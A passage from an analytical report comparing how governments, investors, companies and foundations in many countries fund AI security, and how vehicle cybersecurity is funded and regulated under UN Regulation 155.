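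By far the largest sum in the plan is the "hundreds of billions" of euros that the Commission thinks Europe needs to build its own advanced AI. The Commission argues for this partly on security grounds, since a foreign supplier could switch off a model that European hospitals or armies depend on. But spending on training a European model reduces that dependence without making the model harder to steal or manipulate.

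The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA add that the Commission had not decided whether the plan's instruments would support independent research or only regulatory testing and product rollout. SecureAI does fund outside researchers, but it is still undecided whether the evaluation capacity will support independent research.

### Germany, France and Italy

A fair comparison with the United States would count the budgets of the 27 member states as well as EU programmes, because the member states pay for most public research in Europe. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA found that most G7 countries do not fund research on AI safety and security themselves, and rely on evidence that others produce and pay for. Germany, France and Italy, all G7 members, have each taken a different approach.

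Germany's National Security Council approved an AI security institute in June 2026. It will build on the Federal Office for Information Security and the Federal Network Agency, and will combine model testing with practical cyber defence. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA report no budget for it and no funding of outside research so far. Because the institute builds on these agencies, much of its cost may appear in their accounts.

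German public money does reach outside researchers by other routes. The research ministry opened a first funding call on AI and IT security in 2024. The federal government also pays most of the costs of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, whose researchers helped describe indirect prompt injection in 2023. Because this money is general funding for a research centre, a search for AI security grants would miss it, even though CISPA's work fits the definition almost perfectly.

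France launched its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 as a partnership between existing bodies, including the national cybersecurity authority and specialists in AI and measurement. Its February 2026 roadmap commits it to developing ways to evaluate and certify the security of AI systems. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA could not find out how, or whether, it would fund outside research. The partners presumably pay their own staff, in which case a separate INESIA budget would show only part of the cost.

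France's national audit court examined the first phase of the country's AI strategy, from 2018 to 2022, in a report available through the government information site Vie publique. The state invested €1.3 billion in that phase, and the court called the budget monitoring patchy. If officials struggled to track spending on AI in general, they are unlikely to have a precise figure for AI security.

Procurement records do not show how much governments spend on AI security either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts $505 million in German public contracts for AI between 2013 and 2024, and $320 million in French ones. These totals cover AI of every kind, from translation software to medical imaging, and there is no basis for assuming that a fixed percentage was spent on protecting it.

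Italy has the largest headline figure of the three. A law of September 2025 earmarks up to €1 billion for AI and cybersecurity, which goes to companies as venture capital, according to the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA. The state buys shares that it may later sell at a profit, so the sum is not comparable to research grants, which are not repaid. The €1 billion is also a maximum with no annual schedule, so yearly spending cannot be calculated from it. Companies need not work on AI security to qualify. A start-up selling AI for factory planning could receive money, as could one selling ordinary antivirus software.

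Italy's national cybersecurity agency regulates AI security but does not fund research on it. If a tenth of the €1 billion fund eventually went to firms that protect AI systems, Italy would have invested €100 million in AI security, more than any other sum in this section. If the fund's managers preferred other start-ups, the amount could be close to zero.

Comparisons also risk counting European money twice. Germany, France and Italy are the three largest contributors to the EU budget, so part of SecureAI's €21.2 million comes from them. A table can list national and EU programmes side by side, but it should count each euro only once, under either the EU or the country that contributed it.

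### China

China's government is active in AI security, but its spending is much harder to determine. China has no single counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself abroad as China's equivalent of an AI security institute, debuted around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. These members have their own staff and budgets, and most of them also do a lot of work unrelated to security.

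China's two leading cities each have an institution that works on AI safety. The city government supports the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, founded in 2024. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds large models and studies their risks. Its whole budget would overstate its investment in security, because training models costs far more than attacking them to find weaknesses.

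Chinese spending is also hard to classify because the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A grant for "AI *anquan*" may pay for protection against data poisoning, research on keeping a model's behaviour in line with human intentions, or both. Chinese rules on generative AI also use the term for controls on political content. By the definitions used here, training a chatbot to avoid forbidden topics is not an investment in AI security, but hardening it against users who try to get round the restriction is, because the same method stops users from extracting instructions for a bomb.

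Research grants are the most promising source of documented figures. The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds university projects on attacks against machine learning and on the safety of large models. Its ordinary grants are roughly 500,000 yuan for four years. A hypothetical hundred such grants for AI security would cost about 12.5 million yuan a year, or less than $2 million, so China could support many academics in this field for less than CAISI's annual appropriation. Bigger programmes under the science ministry, and whatever the military and the security services spend, could easily exceed the grants.

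Two international comparisons give no figure for China, though the Centre for Future Generations covered six jurisdictions in detail and veda.ng covered rather more. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA's survey of public funding also leaves the country out. These omissions reflect the sources' coverage and are very little evidence of how much China spends. An estimate based on one laboratory's budget or a handful of grants could be wrong by a factor of ten.

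### Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It tests models itself and commissions no outside research. The government's AI strategy of December 2025, revised in June 2026, widened the institute's job to include cyber defence, specifically protecting critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI. According to the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA, the institute also attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, and in January 2026 it opened these exercises to Japanese security firms.

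The Centre for Future Generations listed the funding of Japan's institute as unclear in 2024. veda.ng reports that the institute has around 23 staff and that the government has promised to double its size and budget, but could not find an audited figure for the result. Even if doubled, its staff would be less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff. Japan does fund outside work through other channels, such as its economic security research programme, which has supported projects on protecting AI from attack.

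South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded laboratory. It is often mentioned alongside the ₩10.1 trillion (about $7 billion) that the government planned to spend on all AI in 2026. According to veda.ng, that figure is industrial policy and unrelated to the institute's running costs. Even 0.1% of it would be $7 million, roughly what Canada promised its institute, so a careless guess at the security share could move South Korea from the bottom of a ranking to the top.

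### Canada, India, Australia and Singapore

Canada has one of the better documented budgets. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the 2024 federal budget committed C$50 million over five years to the country's AI safety institute. That averages C$10 million a year, or about US$7 million. veda.ng found no clear public record of how much the government has spent since. The institute is also known as CAISI, the same acronym as the American centre.

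The Canadian institute, unlike Japan's, funds outside research. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA describe a research programme of about C$27 million on AI safety in general. This money probably comes out of the C$50 million, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

Canada's AI safety institute gave C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*). The grant appears in both Canada's spending and the total that the British fund advertises, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

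Canada's clearest spending on AI security may be the university research on "robust, secure and safe" AI that its research council for science and engineering funds jointly with its signals intelligence agency. The projects run for several years and are worth several million dollars each, and researchers can publish their findings. Such funding from an intelligence agency is unusual, and a comparison of institutes alone would miss it.

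India's figure is the smallest. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national programme worth ₹10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), allocates ₹20.46 crore to its Safe and Trusted AI component. veda.ng cites the parliamentary record for this figure and calculates that it is 0.2% of the total. It averages about ₹4.1 crore a year, or a little under $500,000.

The Safe and Trusted part funds outside work, mostly at universities. Many of its projects concern bias, privacy and deepfakes, although a later one is a tool for penetration-testing language models. India's spending on AI security itself could therefore be even lower than the allocation suggests. However, the ₹20.46 crore covers only one programme and excludes spending by India's defence laboratories and cybersecurity agencies.

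Australia signed the international agreement on AI safety institutes in Seoul in 2024 but announced its own institute only in November 2025, with about A$30 million in funding. If spread over four years, this would come to A$7.5 million a year, or around $5 million. The period is unconfirmed, so this report leaves the annual figure blank.

Singapore's AI safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, an existing research centre that received a S$50 million grant in 2022, two years before it took on the new role. Its work covers privacy technology as well as AI. veda.ng lists a budget of S$10 million a year for the institute on top of that grant, but this may be the same money, since S$50 million spread over five years is also S$10 million a year. Because the centre is part of a university, public funds pay for research as well as testing.

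The S$10 million is close to a common estimate for such a body. According to veda.ng, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put most institutes' budgets at around $10 million a year in October 2024, with Britain far ahead. That estimate is not a reliable substitute for a country's missing budget. It might be roughly right for Japan, whose institute has a staff of about 23, but it would be about twenty times too high for India.

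### The annual sums side by side

The table covers public money outside the United States and Britain. Most of the programmes also pay for safety work or cyber defence, so the sums are upper limits on AI security spending. The dollar values are rounded. A blank means that the annual sum is unknown, not that it is zero or has been kept secret. Seven of the eleven jurisdictions have no annual sum, and only the estimate for the AI Office's safety unit refers to money already being spent.

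| Jurisdiction | Body or programme | Annual sum | Stage | Pays for outside research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office safety unit, staff only | €4–7.5 million ($5–9 million), estimated | Spent | Yes, through a separate €9.08 million tender |
| EU | AI Office, new supervision tasks | €7.7 million ($9 million) in 2027 | Announced | No |
| EU | Horizon Europe, SecureAI | €10.6–21.2 million ($12–25 million) | Announced, awaiting awards | Yes |
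| EU | Digital Europe, AI-based security tools | Up to €5 million ($6 million), averaged over 2025–2027 | Announced | Mainly pays for developing tools |
| Germany | AI security institute | | Announced | Not so far |
| France | INESIA | | | Unclear |
| Italy | Venture capital of up to €1 billion | | Announced | No, it buys shares in companies |
| China | National network, city institutes and research grants | | | Yes, through research grants |
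| Japan | AI safety institute | | | No, but another programme does |
| South Korea | AI safety institute | | | Unclear |
| India | Safe and Trusted AI | ₹4.1 crore (under $0.5 million) | Announced | Yes |
| Canada | AI safety institute | C$10 million ($7 million) | Announced | Yes |
| Australia | AI safety institute | | Announced | Unclear |
| Singapore | AI safety institute | S$10 million ($8 million), unconfirmed | Unclear | Yes, at its host university |

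## How much do companies, investors and foundations spend, and where?

Most of the traceable private money for AI security goes to American firms or comes from American donors. Israel is a clear second in security start-ups, as Britain is in philanthropy. The totals are less precise than government appropriations because investors and companies usually report AI security as part of a larger category. Foundations give about $200 million a year to AI safety and security combined. AI developers may well spend more than that protecting their own systems, but their reported computing and revenue figures allow only a very rough guess.

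### Venture capital

Investors' databases sort start-ups by product, so they can easily group firms that protect AI systems with firms that use AI to protect other systems. Stanford HAI reports that AI firms in "cybersecurity, data protection" raised $8.42 billion worldwide in 2025, or 2.4% of all private investment in AI. This category probably contains more AI for cyber defence than security of AI, because the dataset starts with AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013 and then groups them by focus. The category also has no breakdown by country.

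The country figures below cover either AI firms of all kinds or security start-ups, so none measures spending on AI security alone. Each percentage is a share of its source's world total, and blanks mark missing figures.

| Economy | Venture capital in AI firms, 2025 (OECD) | Private investment in AI firms, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | Funding of security start-ups (Software Strategies Blog) |
|---|---|---|---|
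| United States | $194 billion (75%) | $285.9 billion (83%) | $6.1 billion (71%) |
| EU | $15.8 billion (6%) | | Germany alone: under 10% |
| China | $13.9 billion (5%) | $12.4 billion (4%) | |
| Britain | $13.8 billion (5%) | $5.9 billion (2%) | Under 10% |
| Israel | | $3.6 billion (1%) | $738 million (9%) |

The OECD's figure for Britain is more than twice Stanford HAI's, even though the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only venture capital, while Stanford HAI also includes other private financing, such as private equity. The two must be classifying AI firms, or their home countries, differently. The ranking of countries below the United States therefore depends heavily on which source one uses.

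Software Strategies Blog gives the most useful geographic breakdown for security, though a blog is weaker evidence than official statistics. It counts 119 American companies and 15 Israeli ones. Californian companies raised $2.7 billion, more than all companies outside the United States combined. Israel's share of security funding is about nine times its share of private AI investment, so it specialises in security far more than Britain or Germany does.

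The blog may still understate Israel's position. SecurityWeek's *Israeli Cybersecurity Funding Hits $4.4 Billion Record High* (2025) reports that Israeli cybersecurity firms raised $4.4 billion in 130 rounds in 2025, six times the blog's figure. The count comes from YL Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies, and covers all kinds of cybersecurity. Different years or definitions of a security company could explain part of the gap.

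Only a small part of the $4.4 billion went to securing AI. Security Boulevard's *Funding of Israeli Cybersecurity Soars to Record Levels* (2025) reported that AI security led the seed rounds (a start-up's first substantial funding), with 12 companies in 2025, up from eight the year before. The average seed round was about $9.6 million, based on SecurityWeek's figures of nearly $680 million across 71 rounds. At that average, the 12 companies would have raised about $115 million, more than the British AI Security Institute's £66 million a year. This rough estimate leaves out later rounds, and some of the 12 may sell AI for cyber defence rather than tools for securing AI.

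Much of this money comes from outside Israel. American venture firms led 44 of the seed rounds and Israeli firms led 35, though some rounds had more than one lead investor. Counting investment by the investor's country would therefore move a large part of Israel's total to the United States.

China's investment is the hardest to judge from venture data, which miss most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment Stanford HAI records for China from 2013 to 2025. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either sum went to security.

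Some regions attract so little AI investment of any kind that they can have almost no AI security start-ups. African AI start-ups raised about $14 million across five deals in the second quarter of 2025, or 0.03% of the $47.3 billion raised worldwide (Gorsky, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*).

The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported that Israeli start-ups in all industries raised about $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026, up 45%, and that cybersecurity was among the strongest sectors. The number of funding rounds fell by about 35%, so a few large deals now have more effect on the total. One big round for an AI security company could double a small country's annual total for AI security.

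### Acquisitions

Established security companies have bought many of the start-ups that protect AI. In September 2025 the American company F5 agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI, a Dublin company that tests and filters AI models. At about the same time, Israel's Check Point bought the Swiss company Lakera, which defends language models against prompt injection. Security Boulevard reported that Check Point and other Israeli cybersecurity firms bought 12 domestic start-ups in 2025, although not all sold AI security.

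Purchase prices are a poor measure of investment. F5's $180 million went to CalypsoAI's shareholders, who included the venture funds that had paid for its research. Adding the purchase price to the funds' original investment would count the same work twice. An acquisition shows that a large company expects customers to pay for AI security, and the buyer may then spend more on the product than the start-up could. An acquisition can also move control of a European firm's research abroad while the engineers stay where they are.

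### Security budgets of firms that use AI

For firms that deploy AI made by others, the best official source is the annual survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) draws on responses from 1,080 professionals about their organisations' budgets. The organisations operate in critical sectors, and 83% are large. In 2024 they spent 9% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, and the median organisation spent €1.5 million. The figure covers staff, equipment, software, contractors and outsourced services for all cybersecurity, so it includes the cost of protecting AI but does not show it separately.

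The closest American equivalent is the *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, for which the research company IANS and the recruiter Artico Search surveyed 587 chief information security officers. On average, security accounted for 11.9% of their organisations' IT spending in 2024 and 10.9% in 2025. Those shares are two to three percentage points higher than that of the organisations in the European survey.

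The two-point gap between continents is suggestive, but the mix of industries could account for it, and better data are needed to establish it. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that retail and hospitality companies in one survey spent only 5.8% of their IT budgets on security. As a share of revenue, however, they spent 0.75%, slightly more than the 0.69% in the IANS survey. The retail figures are also hard to reconcile. IT spending averaged 3.9% of revenue, and 5.8% of that would be 0.23% of revenue, less than a third of the reported 0.75%. The averages may come from different groups of respondents.

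The American ratio of security to IT spending fell because security budgets grew by only 4% in 2025, while IT spending grew faster, which IANS attributes partly to AI and cloud infrastructure. Companies can therefore spend more on security every year while the systems they must protect grow faster than the budget.

A companion volume, ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), shows the European results by member state. It is the most promising official source for comparing companies in, for example, Germany and Italy. But the 1,080 respondents across 27 countries average only 40 per country, so one large bank could change a national average considerably.

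### How much of those budgets protects AI?

Surveys consistently find that AI security has become a corporate priority, but they seldom report how much companies spend on it. ETR (2026), a market research company, surveyed 517 technology leaders and found that protecting language models and generative AI had overtaken cloud security as the top priority in security budgets. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, found that 45% saw the need to secure AI and autonomous agents as an important influence on their security spending. Half of the security leaders named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for.

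Securing AI can become a higher priority without attracting much money. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AI dominated new security spending in IANS's 2026 survey, while overall budgets were flat. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) describes overall growth in the same survey as relatively modest. If a European organisation with the median budget of €1.5 million increased it by 4%, the American rate for 2025, and spent the whole increase on securing AI, it would have €60,000, perhaps enough for one junior specialist.

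Gary Brickhouse, the security chief of the American reseller GuidePoint, told Alspach (2026), in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027*, that many organisations might not yet be providing more money to protect their use of AI. He expected that to change in 2027. His remark about current spending is more credible because resellers benefit when budgets rise. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), 58% of respondents considered their current security budgets insufficient for AI-related risks, even though budgets had risen by an average of 5%.

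PwC's survey results look more positive, with 84% of security and finance leaders expecting their cybersecurity budgets to rise, six percentage points more than a year earlier. But the figure doesn't show how large the increases would be, so a 1% rise counts the same as a 50% rise. PwC also sells security advice, so it has an interest in clients feeling unprepared.

The label "AI" is ambiguous in these surveys too. Holmes, in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, reported that large companies had raised planned spending on two kinds of product. The first monitors how employees use AI, which counts as AI security where it stops unauthorised use or catches a hijacked agent. The second uses AI to find software vulnerabilities, which is mostly cyber defence.

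Counting AI used for cyber defence as investment in the security of AI can distort comparisons between countries. PwC India (2025) reported that 46% of Indian businesses put AI at the top of their security budget priorities. The worldwide figure in the same edition of the survey was 36%, according to SC Media's *AI-based security among top budget priorities*. The favourite use was hunting for intruders with AI tools, so India's lead is mainly in AI for cyber defence.

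The Diplomat Bucharest's *PwC* (2026) reported that 74% of companies "in the region" would increase their cybersecurity budgets in 2027, ten points below the world figure. If the region is Central and Eastern Europe, it supplied only 4% of PwC's respondents, or about 160 people. The gap is large enough to be real, but it doesn't measure how much those companies spend, or on what.

Surveys of security chiefs may also miss some AI security spending because other departments pay for it. In PwC's survey, 29% of respondents said the technology function was responsible for AI governance and risk, 26% said a dedicated AI leader was, and 17% said the security function was. If a bank's AI team buys a filter against prompt injection, for example, the bank may record it as part of the cost of its chatbot. The surveys could therefore understate spending by more in countries where AI teams buy their own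 protection.

### What AI developers disclose

Developers' spending matters most for the security of model weights, but their disclosures are mostly about other things. American rules require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks, but not to disclose what this costs. A company's accounts can be accurate without a line for AI security, because the salary of an engineer who protects weights can be recorded under research and development, and the cost of guarding a data centre under infrastructure.

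Developers' safety policies give more detail about methods. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in 2025, for example, it described limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold its models' weights. These limits would make the weights take much longer to steal, which would give the security team more time to notice. The description helps outsiders judge the defence, but it does not include the cost.

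Pledges of resources need the same caution as government announcements. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but it dissolved the team the following year. The pledge was for AI safety, and recording it as money spent on either safety or security would have been a mistake.

One published figure is for the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, launched in 2023. Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA put its initial commitments at more than $10 million. This total includes contributions from three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the developers' own share is smaller. Stanford HAI puts OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 at $16.3 billion and Anthropic's at $6.8 billion, which together is more than 2,000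 times the fund's initial commitments. However, the fund supports outside research, so its size does not show how much the companies spend on their own security teams.

Ordinary companies' security spending gives a very rough idea of what AI developers might spend. Stanford HAI's latest annualised revenue figures are $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. If each spent 0.69% of revenue on security, the average in the IANS survey, they would spend about $300 million a year in total. If each instead spent 10.9% of its IT budget, a figure from the same survey, and computing counts as IT, the total would be about $2.5 billion, eight times as much. These estimates are useful only for showing that developers' spending could easily exceed every known government programme budget in the United States, Britain and the EU.

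The revenue method also suggests that security spending could vary widely between developers. In Stanford HAI's data, France's Mistral AI has annualised revenue of $400 million and China's Z.ai has $53 million. If each spent 0.69% of revenue on security, Mistral would spend less than $3 million a year and Z.ai less than $400,000. A foreign intelligence service can use the same methods against a small company as against a large one, so a small developer has to spend a larger share of its revenue to protect its weights equally well, unless it publishes them, in which case theft is no longer a concern.

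### Foundations

Philanthropy is the smallest of these sources of funding but the best documented. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA mapped donors to AI safety, AI security and cybersecurity for their July 2026 white paper. The largest disclosed sums are below. The annual figures are averages, except for Longview's, which is for 2025. A blank means that no period was stated for the sum.

| Donor | Country | Disclosed sum | Per year | Purpose |
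|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | United States | $330 million by 2023 | | Reducing risks from AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | Britain | Over $204 million by June 2026 | Over $50 million | Reducing risks from AI |
| Hewlett Foundation, Cyber Initiative | United States | $160 million, 2014–2023 | $16 million | Cybersecurity, mainly policy and civic work |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI2050 | United States | $125 million over five years | $25 million | Making AI benefit society |
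| Hewlett Foundation, new initiative | United States | $100 million, 2026–2031 | $20 million | Technology and security, including AI-enabled threats |
| Craig Newmark Philanthropies | United States | $100 million, pledged in 2022 | | Civil cyber defence |

Longview's total includes money it advised other donors to give, so adding up the rows could count some grants twice. Several other funders appear on the map without a sum, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the United States, Founders Pledge in Britain and Effektiv Spenden in Germany.

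Most of the money in the table is not for AI security as defined in this report. The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative, which ended in 2023, supported cybersecurity in general. The first priority of the foundation's new initiative is to protect critical infrastructure from attackers who use AI, not to protect AI systems themselves. Craig Newmark's money helps communities and infrastructure resist ordinary cyberattacks. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical research, with an expected budget of about $40 million, fits the definition better. It was mainly a safety call, but it invited work on jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and hidden backdoors. Coefficient Giving also runs the Navigators Incubator for "securing transformative AI", but the map gives no budget for it.

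Every donor in the table is American or British. The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA found that foundations in continental Europe and Japan approach AI mainly through policy and civil society programmes, and that none funds technical AI safety or security research at scale. The map is illustrative, so it could miss smaller donors, and it excludes China. A German or Japanese researcher can apply to an American foundation, but may wait longer for the money. According to the white paper, one American funder said that five months from call to payment was the best case, and that payments to organisations outside the United States were a particular bottleneck.

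Relying on a few donors is also risky for grantees. The research fund financed by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, committed about $30 million to AI safety in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund closed and its grantees suddenly lost their support. Governments can cut budgets too, but they usually do so at a known point in the year and after public debate.

### Does AI capability get 400 times as much?

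The Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA claim that for every $400 invested each year in advancing AI capabilities, roughly one dollar goes to philanthropically funded research on AI safety and security. That ratio does not follow from the figures in their own footnote, which are hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and about $200 million of giving. At 400 to one, $200 million of giving would mean only $80 billion of investment. Global corporate investment in AI was last that low in 2018, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, the footnote's source for investment.

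The 2026 edition of the index puts corporate AI investment in 2025 at $581.69 billion. Dividing by $200 million gives a ratio of about 2,900 to one. That total is too broad, however, because it includes $214.44 billion of mergers and acquisitions, which largely pay the previous owners of existing companies. Narrower measures bring the ratio down, but none brings it to 400:

| AI investment in 2025 | Sum | Dollars per philanthropic dollar |
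|---|---|---|
| All corporate investment | $581.7 billion | 2,900 |
| The same without mergers and acquisitions | $367.3 billion | 1,800 |
| Private investment only | $344.7 billion | 1,700 |
| Private investment in AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 700 |

The last row is probably the closest to "advancing AI capabilities", because it excludes firms that apply AI to shopping or legal work. It also excludes what large technology companies spend on AI from their own revenue, so the true total is higher. On any reasonable reading, the white paper understates the gap between capability investment and philanthropy.

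The comparison also omits most of the money that protects AI, because it counts neither governments nor companies. Adding the British institute's roughly $89 million a year and CAISI's $10 million raises the $200 million to about $300 million, which lowers the widest ratio from 2,900 to one to about 1,900 to one. Adding corporate spending could lower the ratio much further. Using the rough estimates above for OpenAI and Anthropic, it would be about 1,000 to one if they spend in proportion to revenue and about 200 to one if they spend in proportion to computing. The white paper's ratio falls between those two, but read this way it is a guess about all spending on AI safety and security, not a finding about philanthropy.

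## How much goes to securing vehicles, drones and robots?

Governments publish very little about what they spend on securing vehicles, drones and robots. The clearest American figure is an $11 million request for research on vehicle electronics and cybersecurity in 2024, and the clearest British one is a £3 million research project announced in 2020. Carmakers probably spend far more, because UN Regulation 155 requires them to manage cyber risks before they can sell new models in the EU, Britain and Japan. Investors put billions of dollars into military drones and other defence technology in 2025, but the published totals do not separate out spending on security for the machines.

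### Public research

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, funds research on vehicle cybersecurity. NHTSA's *Annual Modal Research Plans FY 2024* (2023) put the request for its Vehicle Electronics and Cybersecurity programme at $11 million, of which $5 million came from the 2021 infrastructure law. The programme studies deliberate attacks on a car's software, sensors and internal networks, as well as ordinary failures, such as a broken sensor or a driver who misuses a system. Ordinary failures count as safety under the definitions used here, so the $11 million is an upper limit on the programme's requested security funding.

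Congress probably provided less than that. NHTSA requested $58.1 million in ordinary funds for vehicle research in 2024, but its *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025) list only about $34 million under the same heading for that year.

NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* describes the cybersecurity programme without giving a sum, and states that the research budget depends on a new law for surface transport programmes. A rough estimate for 2026 is about $10 million, which assumes the programme gets 9% of the $106.6 million listed for vehicle safety research, the same share as in the 2024 request. The true figure may be lower, because Congress redirected $129 million of the agency's infrastructure money in 2026.

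About two-thirds of the $106.6 million comes from the infrastructure law, and the 2027 tables show no further money from it, so the programme could shrink sharply unless the new transport law fills the gap. NHTSA is also losing staff. It had the equivalent of 782 full-time employees in 2025 and has funding for 590 in 2026, though these figures cover the whole agency, not just cybersecurity staff.

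UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, put £33 million into a programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). The programme covered driverless cars, drones, robots and automated software. UKRI's *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched* lists six research groups in addition to the Southampton hub, and one of them, at Lancaster University, worked on security.

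The Lancaster-led group researching cybersecurity in autonomous systems received £3 million in public funding (Lancaster University, *Lancaster's Security Institute to lead £3M research node to examine cybersecurity in autonomous systems*). Cranfield University's *New research network to improve security for autonomous systems* puts the total at £3.7 million because it includes industry contributions. The public funding was 9% of the programme and, if spent over four years, came to £750,000 a year, or about $1 million.

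Southampton went on to lead a larger consortium, which received £31 million for "responsible and trustworthy AI" of every kind. The money was part of a £54 million government package, announced in *54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The package also included £2 million for 42 business studies on assessing AI, about £48,000 each on average, which covered fairness and privacy as well as security. Neither sum pays for more of the Lancaster group's work on machines, and counting the £54 million as security spending would exaggerate Britain's investment many times over.

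The EU, Japan and China also fund research on automated driving, usually with security as one subject among many. The EU's partnership on connected and automated mobility, for example, can draw on up to €500 million from Horizon Europe for work on subjects from sensors to traffic management. Japan included vehicle cybersecurity in a national automated driving programme that ended in 2023. The five economies cannot be ranked by spending on security research without figures for how much of these programmes' funding goes to security.

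### How UN Regulation 155 makes carmakers pay

UN Regulation 155 puts most of the cost of vehicle security on manufacturers. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers it, but countries outside Europe can apply it too. It covers vehicles with at least one electronic control unit, a small computer that runs a function such as braking. Nearly every new car has several, so the rule applies to conventional cars as well as self-driving ones.

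A manufacturer must first set up a cybersecurity management system, which is a set of procedures and responsibilities. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires procedures for finding and assessing risks, testing vehicles, and detecting and responding to attacks. A national approval authority examines them and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.

The manufacturer then needs approval for each type of vehicle. It has to assess the risks to that type, protect against them and test the protection. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the most serious risks. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer left out part of the risk assessment, failed to protect against a risk it had found, or tested too little.

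These duties continue after the vehicle goes on sale. Suppose a company launches a van in 2027 and stops making it in 2034, and the last one leaves the road in 2055. The company must watch for attacks on that model for 28 years, including 21 after production ends. If the company loses its certificate, the authority can withdraw the van's approval.

Suppliers also pay for vehicle security. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, says that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, but they must identify the risks in their supply chains and pass security requirements on to suppliers. A company that makes brake controllers may therefore hire security engineers and recover the cost by raising its price. The carmaker's accounts would include that cost in the price of the controller and not list it as security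 spending.

The regulation sets no minimum budget. It requires "proportionate" protection and a response to threats within a "reasonable timeframe", so two manufacturers can spend very different amounts and both comply. It also defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. That definition fits a hacked brake controller better than a sticker that makes a car's camera misread a stop sign. A manufacturer might therefore comply while spending little on defending against attacks that exploit machine learning.

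### Where the rule applies

The EU has required approval under the WP.29 cyber security regulation for new types of mass-produced vehicle since July 2022, and for existing types since July 2024. Britain moved later. In July 2024 it accepted vehicles approved under the regulation but did not yet require approval, although Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* had listed Britain with the EU and Japan among the places where the regulation would cover all vehicles by then.

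The rule first becomes compulsory on 1 June 2026, for new types, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025). It will extend to other complete new vehicles in June 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme*. The department had planned to start in February 2026, but manufacturers objected that first-time applicants could not be ready and that the approval authority would have too much work.

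The United States is outside the UN approval scheme. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. *Connected and Exposed* (2025), a study of the rules for internet-connected vehicles, lists damage to a company's reputation as the only risk of ignoring that guidance. This slightly understates NHTSA's power, because the agency can order a recall if a security flaw makes a car unreasonably dangerous.

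Recalls require investigators, however. NHTSA asked for $10 million for defect investigations in 2026, up from $6.6 million, partly to examine automated driving and cybersecurity. Congress instead cut total funding for the agency's enforcement programmes from $19.3 million to $15.7 million, NHTSA reports.

The American government has been stricter about foreign suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned certain Chinese and Russian software for connected and self-driving cars, starting with the 2027 model year. The ban removes one possible route for espionage or sabotage, but it does not require manufacturers to test the remaining software.

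China has its own compulsory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024. *Automotive Cybersecurity Regulations and Standards*, a guide from the software company diconium, describes it as aligned with UN Regulation 155. Both require a cybersecurity management system, but the Chinese standard has its own technical requirements and test methods and does not mention a separate certificate for the system. A company that sells the same car in Germany and China may therefore have to pay for two sets of tests.

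The table puts the rules beside the research sums. A blank means that the sum is unknown.

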